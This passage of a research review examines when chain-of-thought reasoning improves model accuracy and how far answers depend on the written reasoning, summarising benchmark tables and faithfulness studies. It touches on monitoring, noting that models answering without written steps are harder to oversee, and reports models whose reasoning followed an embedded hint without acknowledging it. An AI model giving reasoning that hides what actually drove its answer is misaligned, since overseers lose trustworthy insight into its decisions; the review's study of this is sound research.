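| AutoLogi | Logic puzzles | 83.3 | 89.0 | 5.7 | 8.8 |
| Creative Writing v3 | Creative writing | 80.4 | 84.6 | 4.2 | 2.7 |
| MMLU-Redux | Exam questions | 89.2 | 92.7 | 3.5 | 5.2 |
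| Multi-IF | Instructions in eight languages | 70.2 | 71.9 | 1.7 | 2.3 |
| IFEval | Explicit instructions | 83.2 | 83.4 | 0.2 | 1.8 |
| Arena-Hard | Replies to general requests | 96.1 | 95.6 | −0.5 | 1.0 |

The three largest differences are all on symbolic tasks, and reasoning made almost no difference to following instructions. But its effect also varied widely among tasks of the same type. The larger model improved by 56.8 points on AIME 2025 and 6.8 on MATH-500, although both consist of competition mathematics. It had little left to gain on MATH-500 because it already scored 91.2 percent with reasoning off. The effect on the two sets of logic puzzles differed in the same way.

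Some of the difference on LiveCodeBench may come from the prompt. Alibaba instructed the model to return only the program when reasoning was off, but removed that restriction when reasoning was on.

With reasoning on, both models scored higher on Creative Writing v3, and they gained 0.33 and 0.36 points on WritingBench's ten-point scale. These gains are modest, but about as large as those on exam questions. The report gives no margins of error, so it is hard to tell whether differences this small are more than noise.

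*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) gives newer figures for a model whose reasoning can be turned off or set to one of two levels. The next table shows the scores for the larger version, DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Off | High | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMMT, February 2026 | Competition mathematics | 31.7 | 94.0 | 95.2 |
| MRCR | Retrieval from very long texts | 44.7 | 83.3 | 83.5 |
| LiveCodeBench | Programming problems | 56.8 | 89.8 | 93.5 |
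| GPQA Diamond | Expert-level science | 72.9 | 89.1 | 90.1 |
| SimpleQA-Verified | Short factual questions | 45.0 | 46.2 | 57.9 |
| Chinese-SimpleQA | Short factual questions in Chinese | 75.8 | 77.7 | 84.4 |
| SWE Verified | Fixing software with tools | 73.6 | 79.4 | 80.6 |
| MMLU-Pro | Harder exam questions | 82.9 | 87.1 | 87.5 |

Mathematics scores rose by over 60 points with the reasoning mode on, even though the prompt included "reason step by step" whether the mode was on or off. The off setting also had a context window of only 8,000 tokens, compared with 128,000 and 384,000 for the other two settings, so some long solutions may not have fit. The difference probably reflects how much the model could write, more than whether it reasoned at all.

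Retrieval from long texts improved by almost 39 points, far more than earlier results for non-symbolic tasks would suggest. In *AgentWebBench* (2026), reasoning also raised DeepSeek-V3.2's ranking score on web search from 20.1 to 35.0 percent in one set-up and from 12.3 to 33.4 percent in another. Reasoning made little difference to the same model's longer research reports, which already scored well for clarity and insight.

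Turning reasoning on raised scores for fixing software by only 7 points, although code is a formal language. A model that uses tools can run a program, read the error and try again, so it gets some of the benefit of intermediate results even with reasoning off.

*Do LLMs Really Struggle at NL-FOL Translation?* (2025) tested two Qwen3 models on a symbolic task, translating sentences into formal logic, and found identical average accuracy with reasoning on and off. This fits the earlier finding that chain of thought mainly helps models carry out a plan. Writing a logical formula is more like making the plan, and the task did not require the models to work out what followed from the formula.

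### Recalling facts

The SimpleQA results more directly challenge the idea that only symbolic tasks benefit from reasoning. A question such as who held an office in a given year has no steps to work through, so a model should either know the answer or not.

In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B on such questions, with reasoning on and off. They used 1,000 questions from SimpleQA-Verified and 1,000 from EntityQuestions, whose questions are simple templates filled in with names. The models could not use a search engine.

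Reasoning improved accuracy for all three models on both sets. It also produced correct answers that the models hardly ever gave without it. Gekhman and colleagues sampled up to 100 answers per question and estimated the chance that at least one of *k* answers was right. In some cases reasoning nearly doubled that chance, even for large *k*. If reasoning had only made already likely answers more likely, the chances with and without it should have converged as *k* grew.

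Breaking questions into steps does not explain the improvement. About 90 percent of the SimpleQA-Verified questions need only one fact, and the rest did not benefit more from reasoning, though there were so few of them that the test could have missed a moderate difference.

To find out what did help, Gekhman and colleagues replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with "Let me think." repeated to the same length. The table shows how often a single answer was correct, in percent.

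| Questions | Reasoning off | Filler text | Normal reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA-Verified | 20.6 | 26.2 | 27.9 |
| EntityQuestions | 45.7 | 55.4 | 56.9 |

Meaningless text produced at least three-quarters of the improvement. In 2022, by contrast, a row of dots did not improve LaMDA's arithmetic. The newer model might simply answer better whenever its reasoning mode is on, but repeating "Let me think." helped more than writing it once, so the extra computation seems to matter as well. On SimpleQA-Verified, the benefit grew with the amount of filler up to about 2,000 tokens and then shrank.

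The content of the reasoning mattered more when the model had many attempts. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a wrong name for the tenth king of Nepal without reasoning, but with reasoning it listed the kings in order and got the answer right. Gekhman and colleagues extracted the facts from reasoning like this, removed any statement that gave away the answer, and showed the rest to the model with its reasoning off. This recovered most of the improvement that reasoning gave over many attempts. The other kings act as intermediate results, like partial sums, although no agreed formal system connects them to the answer.

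Recalling facts this way can also lead the model to a wrong answer. On SimpleQA-Verified, 41.4 percent of answers were correct when every fact in the reasoning was true, and 26.4 percent when at least one was false. Part of this gap arises because the model recalls more false facts on harder questions, but a smaller gap remained when Gekhman and colleagues compared answers to the same question.

DeepSeek-V4-Pro also needs more reasoning for recall than for mathematics. The high setting brought nearly all of the improvement on HMMT but only 1.2 of the 12.9 points gained on SimpleQA-Verified, with the rest appearing at the maximum setting. The smaller DeepSeek-V4-Flash needed less reasoning to improve at recall, gaining 5.8 points at the high setting and 11.0 at the maximum. Testing the larger model only at the high setting would have suggested that reasoning does little for factual recall.

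These results may be consistent with the small gains on knowledge tasks found in 2024. Benchmarks such as MMLU and ARC list the possible answers, so a model only has to recognise the right one. In SimpleQA it has to produce a name or a date itself, which leaves more room for reasoning to help.

Other non-symbolic tasks show no such benefit. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) tested how three Claude 4.5 models and Qwen3 32B judge the reliability of sources. All four trusted a source with impossible statistics about as much as one with valid statistics, whether or not they reasoned first. Spotting an impossible number might take only a simple calculation, but the models apparently did not do one. Neither developer's comparison of modes includes a commonsense benchmark, so the earlier results from Xia and colleagues are more relevant there.

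### Easy questions in 72 domains

*OptimalThinkingBench* (Aggarwal, Kim and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark that measures whether models reason too much or too little. One half has 1,327 simple questions in 72 domains, from quantum physics to general knowledge, and 133 of the easier problems from MATH. A typical question is how long a one-metre steel rod is in centimetres. The other half has 11 types of hard puzzle and 60 competition mathematics problems.

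The table gives accuracy in percent for four models that they tested in both modes.

| Model | Simple, off | Simple, on | Hard, off | Hard, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 89.0 | 93.8 | 6.9 | 29.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 95.9 | 98.1 | 14.0 | 47.7 |
| Qwen3-235B | 96.9 | 98.3 | 18.9 | 55.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 97.4 | 99.3 | 32.1 | 58.3 |

Reasoning added 1 to 5 points on the simple questions and 22 to 37 on the hard ones. It also took a lot of compute, with Qwen3-8B writing an average of 1,588 tokens of reasoning per simple question.

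This contrast results partly from how Aggarwal and colleagues chose the questions. They had Llama 4 Maverick write the general questions and kept those it then answered correctly in all eight attempts. Most of these were bound to be easy for other models too. Reasoning still removed about half of Qwen3-8B's few errors and nearly three-quarters of Claude Sonnet 4's. The results from the 72 domains therefore show that easy questions leave little to improve, but are much weaker evidence about whether reasoning helps with history or economics as subjects.

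The hard puzzles, by contrast, were selected because reasoning helps with them. Of 100 types of task, a type was kept only if Qwen3-1.7B with reasoning beat Qwen3-235B, which has more than a hundred times as many parameters, without reasoning by more than 10 points. Only 11 types qualified. They cover games, algorithms, graphs, arithmetic, geometry and logic, and a program can check the answers to all of them. The benchmark therefore cannot show whether reasoning would have helped as much with hard questions about people or texts.

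Its most useful result is that models did not adjust well to the difficulty of mathematics problems, which appear in both halves. GPT-OSS-20B wrote about ten times as much on the easy mathematics problems as on the general questions. Across the 72 domains, models wrote more about engineering and economics than about history, but accuracy did not improve significantly more in the domains with longer reasoning. Models also wrote longer reasoning when the answer was a number, even though many of these questions asked only for a simple fact. The longer reasoning did not improve accuracy for four of the five models tested.

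Telling a reasoning model to think step by step does little for its accuracy. When Aggarwal and colleagues gave Qwen3 models this instruction, the models wrote about 10 percent more on simple questions, and their accuracy slipped from 96.7 to 96.4 percent. On hard questions, accuracy went from 43.1 to 43.2 percent. Telling the models not to overthink cut the length of their output on simple questions by 23 percent with no loss of accuracy.

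*Prompting Science Report 2* (Meincke, Mollick and colleagues, 2025), a Wharton School study, reached a similar conclusion on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 of the harder GPQA questions. The study asked each question 25 times per prompt. For models not trained to reason, a request for step-by-step reasoning generally raised average accuracy modestly, but it also introduced errors on questions they otherwise got right. Models trained to reason gained little or nothing and took longer to reply. These models were already reasoning without being asked, so the result does not mean that reasoning was useless to them.

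### Mathematics without written reasoning

Reasoning models improve by writing more, but models are also getting better at answering immediately. Ryan Greenblatt's *Measuring no CoT math time horizon (single forward pass)* (2025) measured this on easy mathematics problems, partly because a model that can reason without writing is harder to monitor. Greenblatt required an immediate answer and reported each model's time horizon, which is the time a human needs to solve problems that the model gets right half the time.

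Claude Opus 4.5, released in late 2025, had a horizon of about 3.5 minutes, and horizons had been doubling about every nine months. If that continued, models released in mid-2027 would reach about 14 minutes. The figure in minutes is rough because a language model estimated how long people would need for each problem. The doubling time is more reliable, provided those estimates are not much worse for long problems than for short ones.

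Older benchmarks show the same trend. On GSM8K, accuracy with direct answers rose from 17.9 percent for PaLM in 2022 to 62.2 percent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024 and 90.2 percent for Qwen4-Max in 2026. Qwen4-Max also got 83.9 percent right on MATH-500 when Ariel and colleagues forced it to begin with its answer. These scores could exaggerate the progress, because the prompts differ and newer models may have memorised these old public problems.

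Most open models are far behind. The 29 smaller models in the same study had a median forced score of 22.3 percent on MATH-500. *Post-Reasoning* (Sin, Bhardwaj and Poria, 2026) also reports low scores for direct answers. Qwen3.5 27B got 46.7 percent on GSM8K, 27.8 percent on AMC 8, a competition for younger students, and 8.4 percent on the harder HMMT problems.

Sin and colleagues raised some of these scores without letting the model reason first. They told it to answer immediately and then justify the answer. The justification comes too late to affect the answer, so any improvement must come from the instruction itself. Across ten open models, accuracy rose by an average of 4.5 points on AMC 8 but only 0.1 on GSM8K. Llama 3.3 70B improved most on AMC 8, from 19.8 to 28.7 percent. The wording of a request for direct answers can therefore change the measured gain from reasoning, even when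 the model never reasons before answering.

Written reasoning can remain just as useful when models get better at answering directly. *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) replaced the reasoning of four Qwen3 models with filler text and measured how much accuracy they lost on MATH-500. The larger models solved more problems without their reasoning, but all four lost 52 to 60 points. The larger models also solved more problems with reasoning, so the number they could solve only with it stayed about the same. They could directly answer some problems for which the smaller models needed reasoning, but they needed it for harder ones that the smaller models could not solve at all.

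### Why a fixed list of tasks goes out of date

Listing mathematics as a task that needs reasoning was a good guide for the models of 2024. Qwen4-Max, however, needs reasoning for harder competition problems but not for most GSM8K problems. Listing factual questions as a task that doesn't need reasoning is also too simple, since reasoning helps when a model knows a fact but cannot easily produce it. A useful list would have to specify the model, the difficulty of the questions and the amount of reasoning allowed, and someone would need to recheck it for each new model.

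Aggarwal and colleagues tested an alternative, a router that labels each question simple or complex and turns reasoning on only for the complex ones. With Qwen3 models, it cut the average reasoning on simple questions from 1,544 to 876 tokens, while accuracy on them fell from 97.0 to 95.9 percent. On hard questions, accuracy fell from 45.9 to 41.7 percent, compared with 13.7 percent for models without reasoning. The router therefore kept most of the accuracy gain from reasoning on hard questions, but the models still did a lot of reasoning on questions that did not need it and none on some that did.

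Developers increasingly let the model decide whether to reason. According to Anthropic's documentation page *Steering thinking*, Claude judges for each request whether to reason and how much. Users can set an effort level, but even the highest does not guarantee reasoning. According to Google's developer guide *Gemini が考えています*, users cannot turn reasoning off in Gemini 3 Pro, and the lowest setting of Gemini 3 Flash makes reasoning unlikely but still possible.

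These changes make the same-model comparison harder to repeat. Comparing low effort with high effort can understate the benefit of reasoning, because the model may still reason at low effort on the questions where reasoning helps most. Comparing replies that contain reasoning with those that don't is worse, because the model tends to reason about harder questions and so could look less accurate when it reasons. Developers may also publish fewer of the necessary figures. The main results table in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) lists every model at maximum effort only, whereas the report on DeepSeek-V4 included scores with reasoning off.

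## Whether task type predicts how much the answer depends on the reasoning

A chain of thought can change many individual answers while barely changing accuracy. Suppose a model answers 100 questions directly and gets 60 right. With a chain of thought, it corrects 8 wrong answers but gets 7 previously right ones wrong, so it scores 61. Its score rises by only 1 point even though 15 answers changed. Changes from one wrong option to another would add to the 15 without affecting the score.

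The gain does set a lower limit on how many answers changed:

gain = share corrected − share spoiled

share changed ≥ share corrected + share spoiled

The percentage of answers that chain of thought changes must be at least as large as the gain or loss in accuracy, in percentage points. Sprague and colleagues found an average gain of 52.2 points on GSM8K, so chain of thought must have changed at least 52 percent of the answers on average.

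Chain of thought can change many answers even when it barely changes accuracy. Two correct answers to the same question are the same, so an answer can change only if the model was wrong with at least one method. The share of answers that change therefore cannot exceed the sum of the two error rates, which is small when accuracy is high. On commonsense questions, the same 14 models were wrong 25.2 percent of the time with direct answers and 24.3 percent with chain of thought, so anywhere from about 1 to 50 percent of their answers could have changed.

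An answer can change for reasons other than the content of the reasoning. If the model samples its replies at random, some answers will differ between two runs of the same prompt. Extra tokens may also help regardless of their content, as the repeated "Let me think." did for Gemini 2.5 Flash on factual questions. Removing the reasoning also disrupts the format of the reply. *Why2Speak* (2026) found that the format disruption alone changed answers, so raw counts of changed answers greatly overstated how much a model depended on its reasoning. Compared with neutral filler text, the content of the reasoning still had a modest but reliable effect.

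### Cutting and corrupting the reasoning

The best-known tests of reliance come from Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. They used an Anthropic model with 175 billion parameters and eight multiple-choice datasets. Its chains of thought were short, about four sentences on average, and the researchers changed them in several ways:

- **Cutting short:** they kept only the first few sentences and asked for the answer.
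- **Inserting a mistake:** another model rewrote one sentence to contain an error, and the original model continued from there.
- **Filler:** they replaced the whole chain with dots.

One problem asks what percentage of a population owns at least four televisions, given that 30 percent own a television and 24 percent of those people own at least four. The correct answer is 7.2 percent. When the inserted mistake changed 24 to 20, the model followed the altered reasoning and worked out 6 percent. That was not among the options, and the model chose 4.67 percent instead of the correct answer.

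The table gives the results by dataset. The last two columns show roughly what share of answers changed, averaged over the places where the researchers cut the chain or inserted a mistake. The "possible change" column shows the two limits above, calculated from the reported accuracies, for the case where the whole chain is missing.

| Dataset | Direct accuracy (%) | Gain (points) | Possible change (%) | Cut short | Mistake inserted |
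|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 28 | 15.3 | 15–100 | 0.44 | 0.52 |
| LogiQA (logic) | 42 | 1.0 | 1–100 | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 68 | 3.8 | 4–61 | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| HellaSwag (completing a text) | 71 | −4.7 | 5–63 | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 59 | 4.4 | 4–78 | 0.11 | 0.20 |
| OpenBookQA (school science) | 82 | 2.7 | 3–34 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| ARC Challenge (school science) | 88 | 2.3 | 2–22 | 0.05 | 0.11 |
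| ARC Easy (school science) | 96 | 0.8 | 1–8 | 0.02 | 0.07 |

The accuracy gain from chain-of-thought was a poor guide to how much the answers depended on the reasoning. Accuracy on LogiQA rose by only 1 point, but its answers were the second most dependent on the reasoning. Accuracy on HellaSwag fell, but its answers depended on the reasoning about as much as MMLU's did. Across the eight datasets, the correlation between the gain and the cut-short score was 0.72, but it fell to −0.10 without AQuA.

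Accuracy with direct answers predicts reliance much better. The rank correlation is −0.92, so the model tended to rely more on its reasoning where it did worse without it. Lanham and colleagues offered this as one explanation for the model's reliance on reasoning in AQuA and LogiQA. They also considered that both datasets involve logical reasoning, but doubted that task type was responsible because reliance on the same dataset varied with model size. On seven of the eight datasets, a 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer after reasoning more often than the 175-billion-parameter model did. Models also changed their answers less often on addition problems with fewer numbers to add.

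Filler did not raise accuracy on any of the eight datasets, and reworded reasoning worked about as well as the original. Both results suggest that where the reasoning helped this model, it helped because of its content.

### The accuracy objection

Lanham and colleagues compared models of different sizes by how often each gave the same answer with and without a chain of thought. Bentham, Stringham and Marasović (2024) questioned this measure in *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*. They repeated the comparison with three families of open models and found that some weak models kept the same answer only because they favoured a particular answer letter. To correct for this, they shuffled the options, measured how often the model's direct answer kept the same letter, and divided the share of unchanged answers by that rate.

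After the correction, accuracy accounted for 74 percent of the measure's variation across models and datasets, up from 2.5 percent. Bentham and colleagues concluded that a high score may show only that a model is good at the task, and they rejected the idea that a more accurate model must give less faithful explanations.

The correction probably creates some of this relationship. Suppose two models both keep 80 percent of their answers after reasoning. One chooses mostly by letter and picks the same letter 90 percent of the time after shuffling, so its corrected score is 0.8 / 0.9, or about 0.9. The other picks the correct option wherever it appears. With four options, it picks the same letter only about 25 percent of the time after shuffling, so its score is 0.8 / 0.25, or 3.2. The correction therefore raises the scores of accurate models even if their answers depend on the reasoning just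 as much as those of less accurate models.

The objection does not depend on that correction, however. On ARC Easy, removing the reasoning could have changed at most 8 percent of the answers, whatever the reasoning contained. The low score accurately measures reliance, because the model rarely needed the text. But it doesn't show that the text misdescribes how the model reached its answer, since the model might go through similar steps internally.

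Task types should therefore be compared at similar levels of accuracy. In the table, MMLU and HellaSwag are closest in accuracy. MMLU contains exam questions and HellaSwag contains everyday situations, and their gains from chain-of-thought have opposite signs, but their reliance scores are nearly identical.

The effect of model size can also reverse when models cannot do a task without written steps. *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?* (2026) used problems that require a model to track a series of swaps, with every intermediate result known. With four or more swaps and no chain of thought, every capable model scored about 4 percent, the same as guessing. On these problems, larger models followed their written steps more closely than smaller ones.

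### Small gains on soft reasoning

A small gain could mean that the reasoning changed few answers, or that it changed many, some from wrong to right and others from right to wrong. Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics*, tested this on CommonsenseQA, StrategyQA, MuSR, the LSAT and GPQA. They chose these mainly because Sprague and colleagues had found little or no gain on them. They recorded each model's answer before any reasoning, then measured how the probability of its final answer changed after each step.

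Ordinary instruction-tuned models, such as Qwen2.5-32B, changed their answer in 25 percent of cases on average, and two reasoning models did so in 24 percent. Distilled models, which had learned from the written reasoning of a stronger model, changed theirs in 65 percent. All the models were tested on the same type of task, so how a model was trained made a large difference to how much its answer depended on the reasoning.

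The distilled models' high figure may partly come from poor first answers. These models had learned to reason before answering, and their answers were much more uncertain at the start. The probability of their final answer often jumped at the last step. This may be because the model states its answer there, though Lewis-Lim and colleagues took the jump as a sign that the whole chain was necessary.

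For most of the instruction-tuned models, the probability hardly changed during the reasoning, except on GPQA, where it varied more even though the reasoning often did not help. This fits the results from 2023. A model's answer changes more during reasoning when the questions are harder for it.

### Answers that are readable before the reasoning ends

Researchers can also test whether a model's final answer is predictable before it finishes reasoning. They train a probe, a small program that predicts this answer from the model's internal activations, the numbers that the network computes for each token. If the probe can predict the answer early in the reasoning, the rest of the reasoning may have little effect on it.

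*Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compared such probes with two other methods on DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B. One method stopped the model partway through its reasoning and forced it to answer. The other used a second model to check whether the unfinished reasoning had already reached an answer.

On MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of MMLU, the probe and the forced answers were accurate from the start, while the second model could not identify the answer until much later. On GPQA Diamond, all three methods started near chance and improved gradually. The researchers also measured how differently the accuracy of the probe and of the second model rose during the reasoning. A difference near zero means that the text and the internal answer developed together. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference was 0.417 on MMLU-Redux and 0.012 on GPQA Diamond. For GPT-OSS, the contrast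 between the two benchmarks was weaker, with differences of 0.435 and 0.227.

In one MMLU question about the term "New World Order", the probe assigned more than 90 percent confidence to DeepSeek-R1's answer from the first step. The model still wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times. In another question, about the output of a line of Python, the probe first predicted the answer for Python 2, then switched at step 38, when the model wrote that the question was about Python 3.

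Boppana and colleagues suggest that MMLU mostly requires recall and GPQA requires several steps of reasoning. But GPQA is also much harder, so comparing these two benchmarks cannot separate the effect of task type from that of difficulty. Their comparison of smaller DeepSeek models is more informative because it used only MMLU questions. A probe could decode the largest model's answer almost at once, while the probe for the smallest model started near chance and improved sharply only in the second half of the reasoning. The same question can therefore require much more reasoning from one model than from another.

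Even when a probe can read the answer early, some of the remaining text may still be useful. In about 41 percent of DeepSeek-R1's MMLU answers, the probe's confidence was at least 90 percent from start to finish. Words of reconsideration or sudden realisation were more than twice as common per step in the other answers, so these words probably reflected real uncertainty.

*When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) tested the effect of cutting off late reasoning and found evidence of padding on some symbolic tasks too. On BIG-Bench Hard's logical deduction and object-tracking tasks, as well as on MMLU-Pro, the model appeared to keep writing empty text after it had settled on an answer. The paper found no such effect on MATH-500 or GPQA Diamond, where the late steps were still useful.

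### Why mathematics can look both dependent and independent

Different tests on mathematics give opposite results. *Ceiling of a Task* found that replacing the reasoning with filler lowered Qwen3-32B's score by 82 points on AIME 2024, a set of competition problems. But when Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, inserted a wrong step into solutions to GSM8K problems, Gemma 2 9B still almost always reached the right answer.

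Jia and Mu started with questions that a model had answered correctly in at least three steps. They altered one step, deleted everything after it and let the model continue. The next table gives each model's normal accuracy and the share of altered solutions that ended in a wrong answer, both in percent.

| Benchmark | Gemma 2 9B, accuracy | Gemma 2 9B, wrong after error | Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy | Llama 3.1 8B, wrong after error |
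|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 86.5 | 3.9 | 55.3 | 12.4 |
| MMLU | 74.8 | 22.3 | 40.8 | 62.8 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 57.9 | 40.9 | 40.1 | 65.5 |

GSM8K has the largest gain of these benchmarks but the lowest reliance by this measure. Jia and Mu concluded that models ignore their own reasoning on easy tasks and follow it on hard ones. But a model that continues after an error can write out the correct calculation again, so reaching the right answer despite a wrong step does not show that it could have found the answer without any written steps.

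The type of error cannot explain the difference between datasets. Jia and Mu mostly changed numbers in GSM8K and wrote misleading statements for the other two datasets, but misleading statements in GSM8K led to wrong answers only 6.5 percent of the time. Changed numbers in BIG-Bench Hard's multi-step arithmetic led to wrong answers 64.5 percent of the time. Both tasks are arithmetic, so whether a task is symbolic does not determine how often a model follows a mistake.

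Reliance on the reasoning varied almost as much among MMLU subjects. Gemma 2 9B gave a wrong answer after 7.5 percent of the inserted errors in high-school psychology and 53.7 percent in global facts, even though both mostly test knowledge. Errors had more effect in subjects that were harder for the model.

Some of the rates are probably too high, because any wrong final answer counted as a case of following the error. Two people checked a random sample and found that the model had followed the error in 24 percent of the BIG-Bench Hard cases, compared with 44 percent under the study's own labels. The order of the three benchmarks stayed the same. Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on GSM8K was also only 55.3 percent, far below the 85.4 percent that Sprague and colleagues measured, so its answers may have been hard to read or its replies cut off.

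In a third model, distilled from DeepSeek-R1, errors also led to wrong answers more often on benchmarks where its normal accuracy was lower, but less often than in Llama by a wide margin on all three. Its rates were 2.7 percent on MMLU (normal accuracy 52.4 percent), 5.1 percent on GSM8K (38.5 percent) and 16.8 percent on BIG-Bench Hard (20.2 percent). Its training in long reasoning may have made it better at catching mistakes.

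Removing single sentences has a similar weakness. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026) found that chain of thought raised DeepSeek-V3.2's accuracy on GSM8K by 55 points, but removing one sentence changed the answer only 3.6 percent of the time. On a sentiment task, chain of thought lowered the model's accuracy by 1 point, but removing one sentence changed the answer 10.8 percent of the time. A mathematical solution often repeats its results, so another sentence can supply what the missing one contained. Some of the study's gains are also doubtful. One model scored 3 percent on two-way sentiment questions when it answered directly, far below the 50 percent expected from guessing, which suggests a problem with the format or scoring even though the researchers tried several prompts.

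Once the reasoning is complete, the model may only need to find the answer in it. When *Ceiling of a Task* kept only the first half of Qwen3-32B's reasoning on AIME 2024, accuracy was 33.3 percent, and that half already contained the answer for 38.3 percent of the problems. Shuffling the sentences of a finished chain changed accuracy by at most 4.5 points for any of the four models on any of the three problem sets. Shuffling the tokens lowered accuracy as much as removing the reasoning.

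An answer stated in the chain of thought can override the reasoning around it. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) tested a small Qwen model on 150 commonsense questions. The model scored 82 percent with its normal reasoning, but only 10 percent when the chain contained a conflicting answer. The study found the same effect in arithmetic. A test that changes the stated answer can therefore show high reliance on the reasoning in almost any task, even if the model hardly uses the steps that lead to that answer.

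### The same questions in different languages

Asking the same questions in several languages can separate task type from what the model knows. *The Reliance Hypothesis* (Resck, Sun and colleagues, 2026) did this with four small open models and MMLU questions translated into seven languages. The models had probably seen far more text in English than in Yoruba, for example, so they could recall fewer facts in Yoruba.

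The researchers chose four subjects that mostly require knowledge, including world religions and medicine, and four that require mathematics or logic. They altered the models' reasoning in several ways, such as replacing one word with its opposite. On knowledge questions, this replacement affected the probability of the model's answer in 4 percent of cases in English and 35 percent in Yoruba.

The contrast also appeared when a model answered the same questions in both languages. On knowledge subjects, the one-word change altered only the Yoruba answer 80 times and only the English answer 9 times. On mathematics and logic, the figures were 73 and 40. Knowing less in a language therefore increased reliance on the reasoning mainly for questions that the model might otherwise have answered from memory, since a calculation has to be worked out in either language.

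Task type does matter here, because it predicts how a model's reliance on its reasoning changes when it has less relevant knowledge. But the difference was small for one of the four models. Also, only 35 percent of replies in Yoruba were valid, compared with 97 percent in English, so the Yoruba results come from a selected set of questions. Difficulty does not fully explain the results. Models relied more on their reasoning in languages where they were less confident, but within a language, their less confident answers did not depend on the reasoning any more than the others.

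### Moving internal states into a direct answer

In November 2026, Mehrafarin and Konstas tested whether a reasoning model's internal states contain the answer in a form the model can use without the written text. They used Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B on GSM8K, StrategyQA and 23 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard. The table shows the average gain from ordinary chain of thought for each type of task, calculated from their figures for individual tasks.

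| Type of task | Tasks | Llama 3.1 8B, gain | Qwen 2.5 7B, gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 3 | 59.7 | 62.3 |
| Logical | 6 | 26.5 | 21.8 |
| Time and changing states | 6 | 26.3 | 38.2 |
| Spatial | 2 | 21.0 | 18.5 |
| Language | 4 | 6.5 | 7.8 |
| Causes, commonsense and knowledge | 4 | 3.0 | 0.8 |

These gains follow the usual order. The researchers then ran each question twice, once with a chain of thought and once asking for only the answer. They copied the model's internal state at one token of the reasoning into the direct run, just before the answer began, and checked whether the model answered correctly. On average, 17 percent of the copied states led to a correct answer for Llama and 28 percent for Qwen.

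They combined the successful and unsuccessful states for each question into a direction, and turned the direct run's internal state towards it. This produced the large improvement in Llama's direct answers described earlier. Qwen's average accuracy rose from 52 to 86 percent, compared with 77 percent for chain of thought. When they instead turned the state towards the average of the unsuccessful states, accuracy fell to 9 percent for Llama and 16 percent for Qwen.

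The method worked on nearly every type of task, including film recommendations, where chain of thought lowered accuracy. But the method used the correct answers to choose successful states, and a chain of thought of about 200 tokens provides many states to try. On a true-or-false question, some of these states will give the right answer by chance. The direction may then contain little more than "true" or "false". That would also explain why a single direction averaged over all the questions in a task did not improve accuracy.

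This objection applies less to arithmetic, because a random state is unlikely to produce the right number. Arithmetic also still required some writing. With the new direction, Llama wrote an average of 39 tokens on GSM8K and 55 on multi-step arithmetic, but only 3 on Boolean expressions, which are also symbolic. The experiment shows that a much shorter text is often enough, but not which parts of the original reasoning the model used for its original answer.

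### What a reader can learn from the reasoning

Task type best predicts how much the answer depends on the reasoning when the task requires a long calculation that the model cannot do in one pass. Reasoning produces large gains on these tasks, so removing it must change many answers. In *Ceiling of a Task*, for example, a model has to follow a series of rotations and name the final position out of 60. Qwen3-32B scored 62 percent on four rotations with its full reasoning, and no Qwen3 model scored above 3 percent without it.

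For other tasks, the type is a weak predictor of how much the answer depends on the reasoning. A model may answer a commonsense question from memory or change its answer while reasoning, and a small average gain doesn't show which happened. The same model's performance without reasoning is a better predictor, although the model's training and the language of the question also matter. Even in mathematics, a model may need to write out its working, but its answer may not depend on any particular sentence of it.

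Anyone reading the reasoning to learn why a model gave its answer should be most cautious when the model could easily have answered without it. Even if the reasoning supports the answer well, the model may have reached that answer before writing it. A reader with access to the model can test a step that seems decisive by changing it and letting the model continue. If the answer changes in a way that follows from the edit, the step probably mattered. If the answer stays the same, the model may have ignored the step, corrected it or used the same information from elsewhere in the text.

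Reasoning that strongly affects an answer does not necessarily explain it fully, either. Lewis-Lim and colleagues added hints to their questions, such as a statement that a Stanford professor favoured a particular option. In some distilled models, the reasoning steadily raised the probability of the suggested answer but never mentioned the hint's influence. Reasoning models sometimes acknowledged that influence, but they had favoured the suggested answer from the start, and their reasoning had little effect on it.
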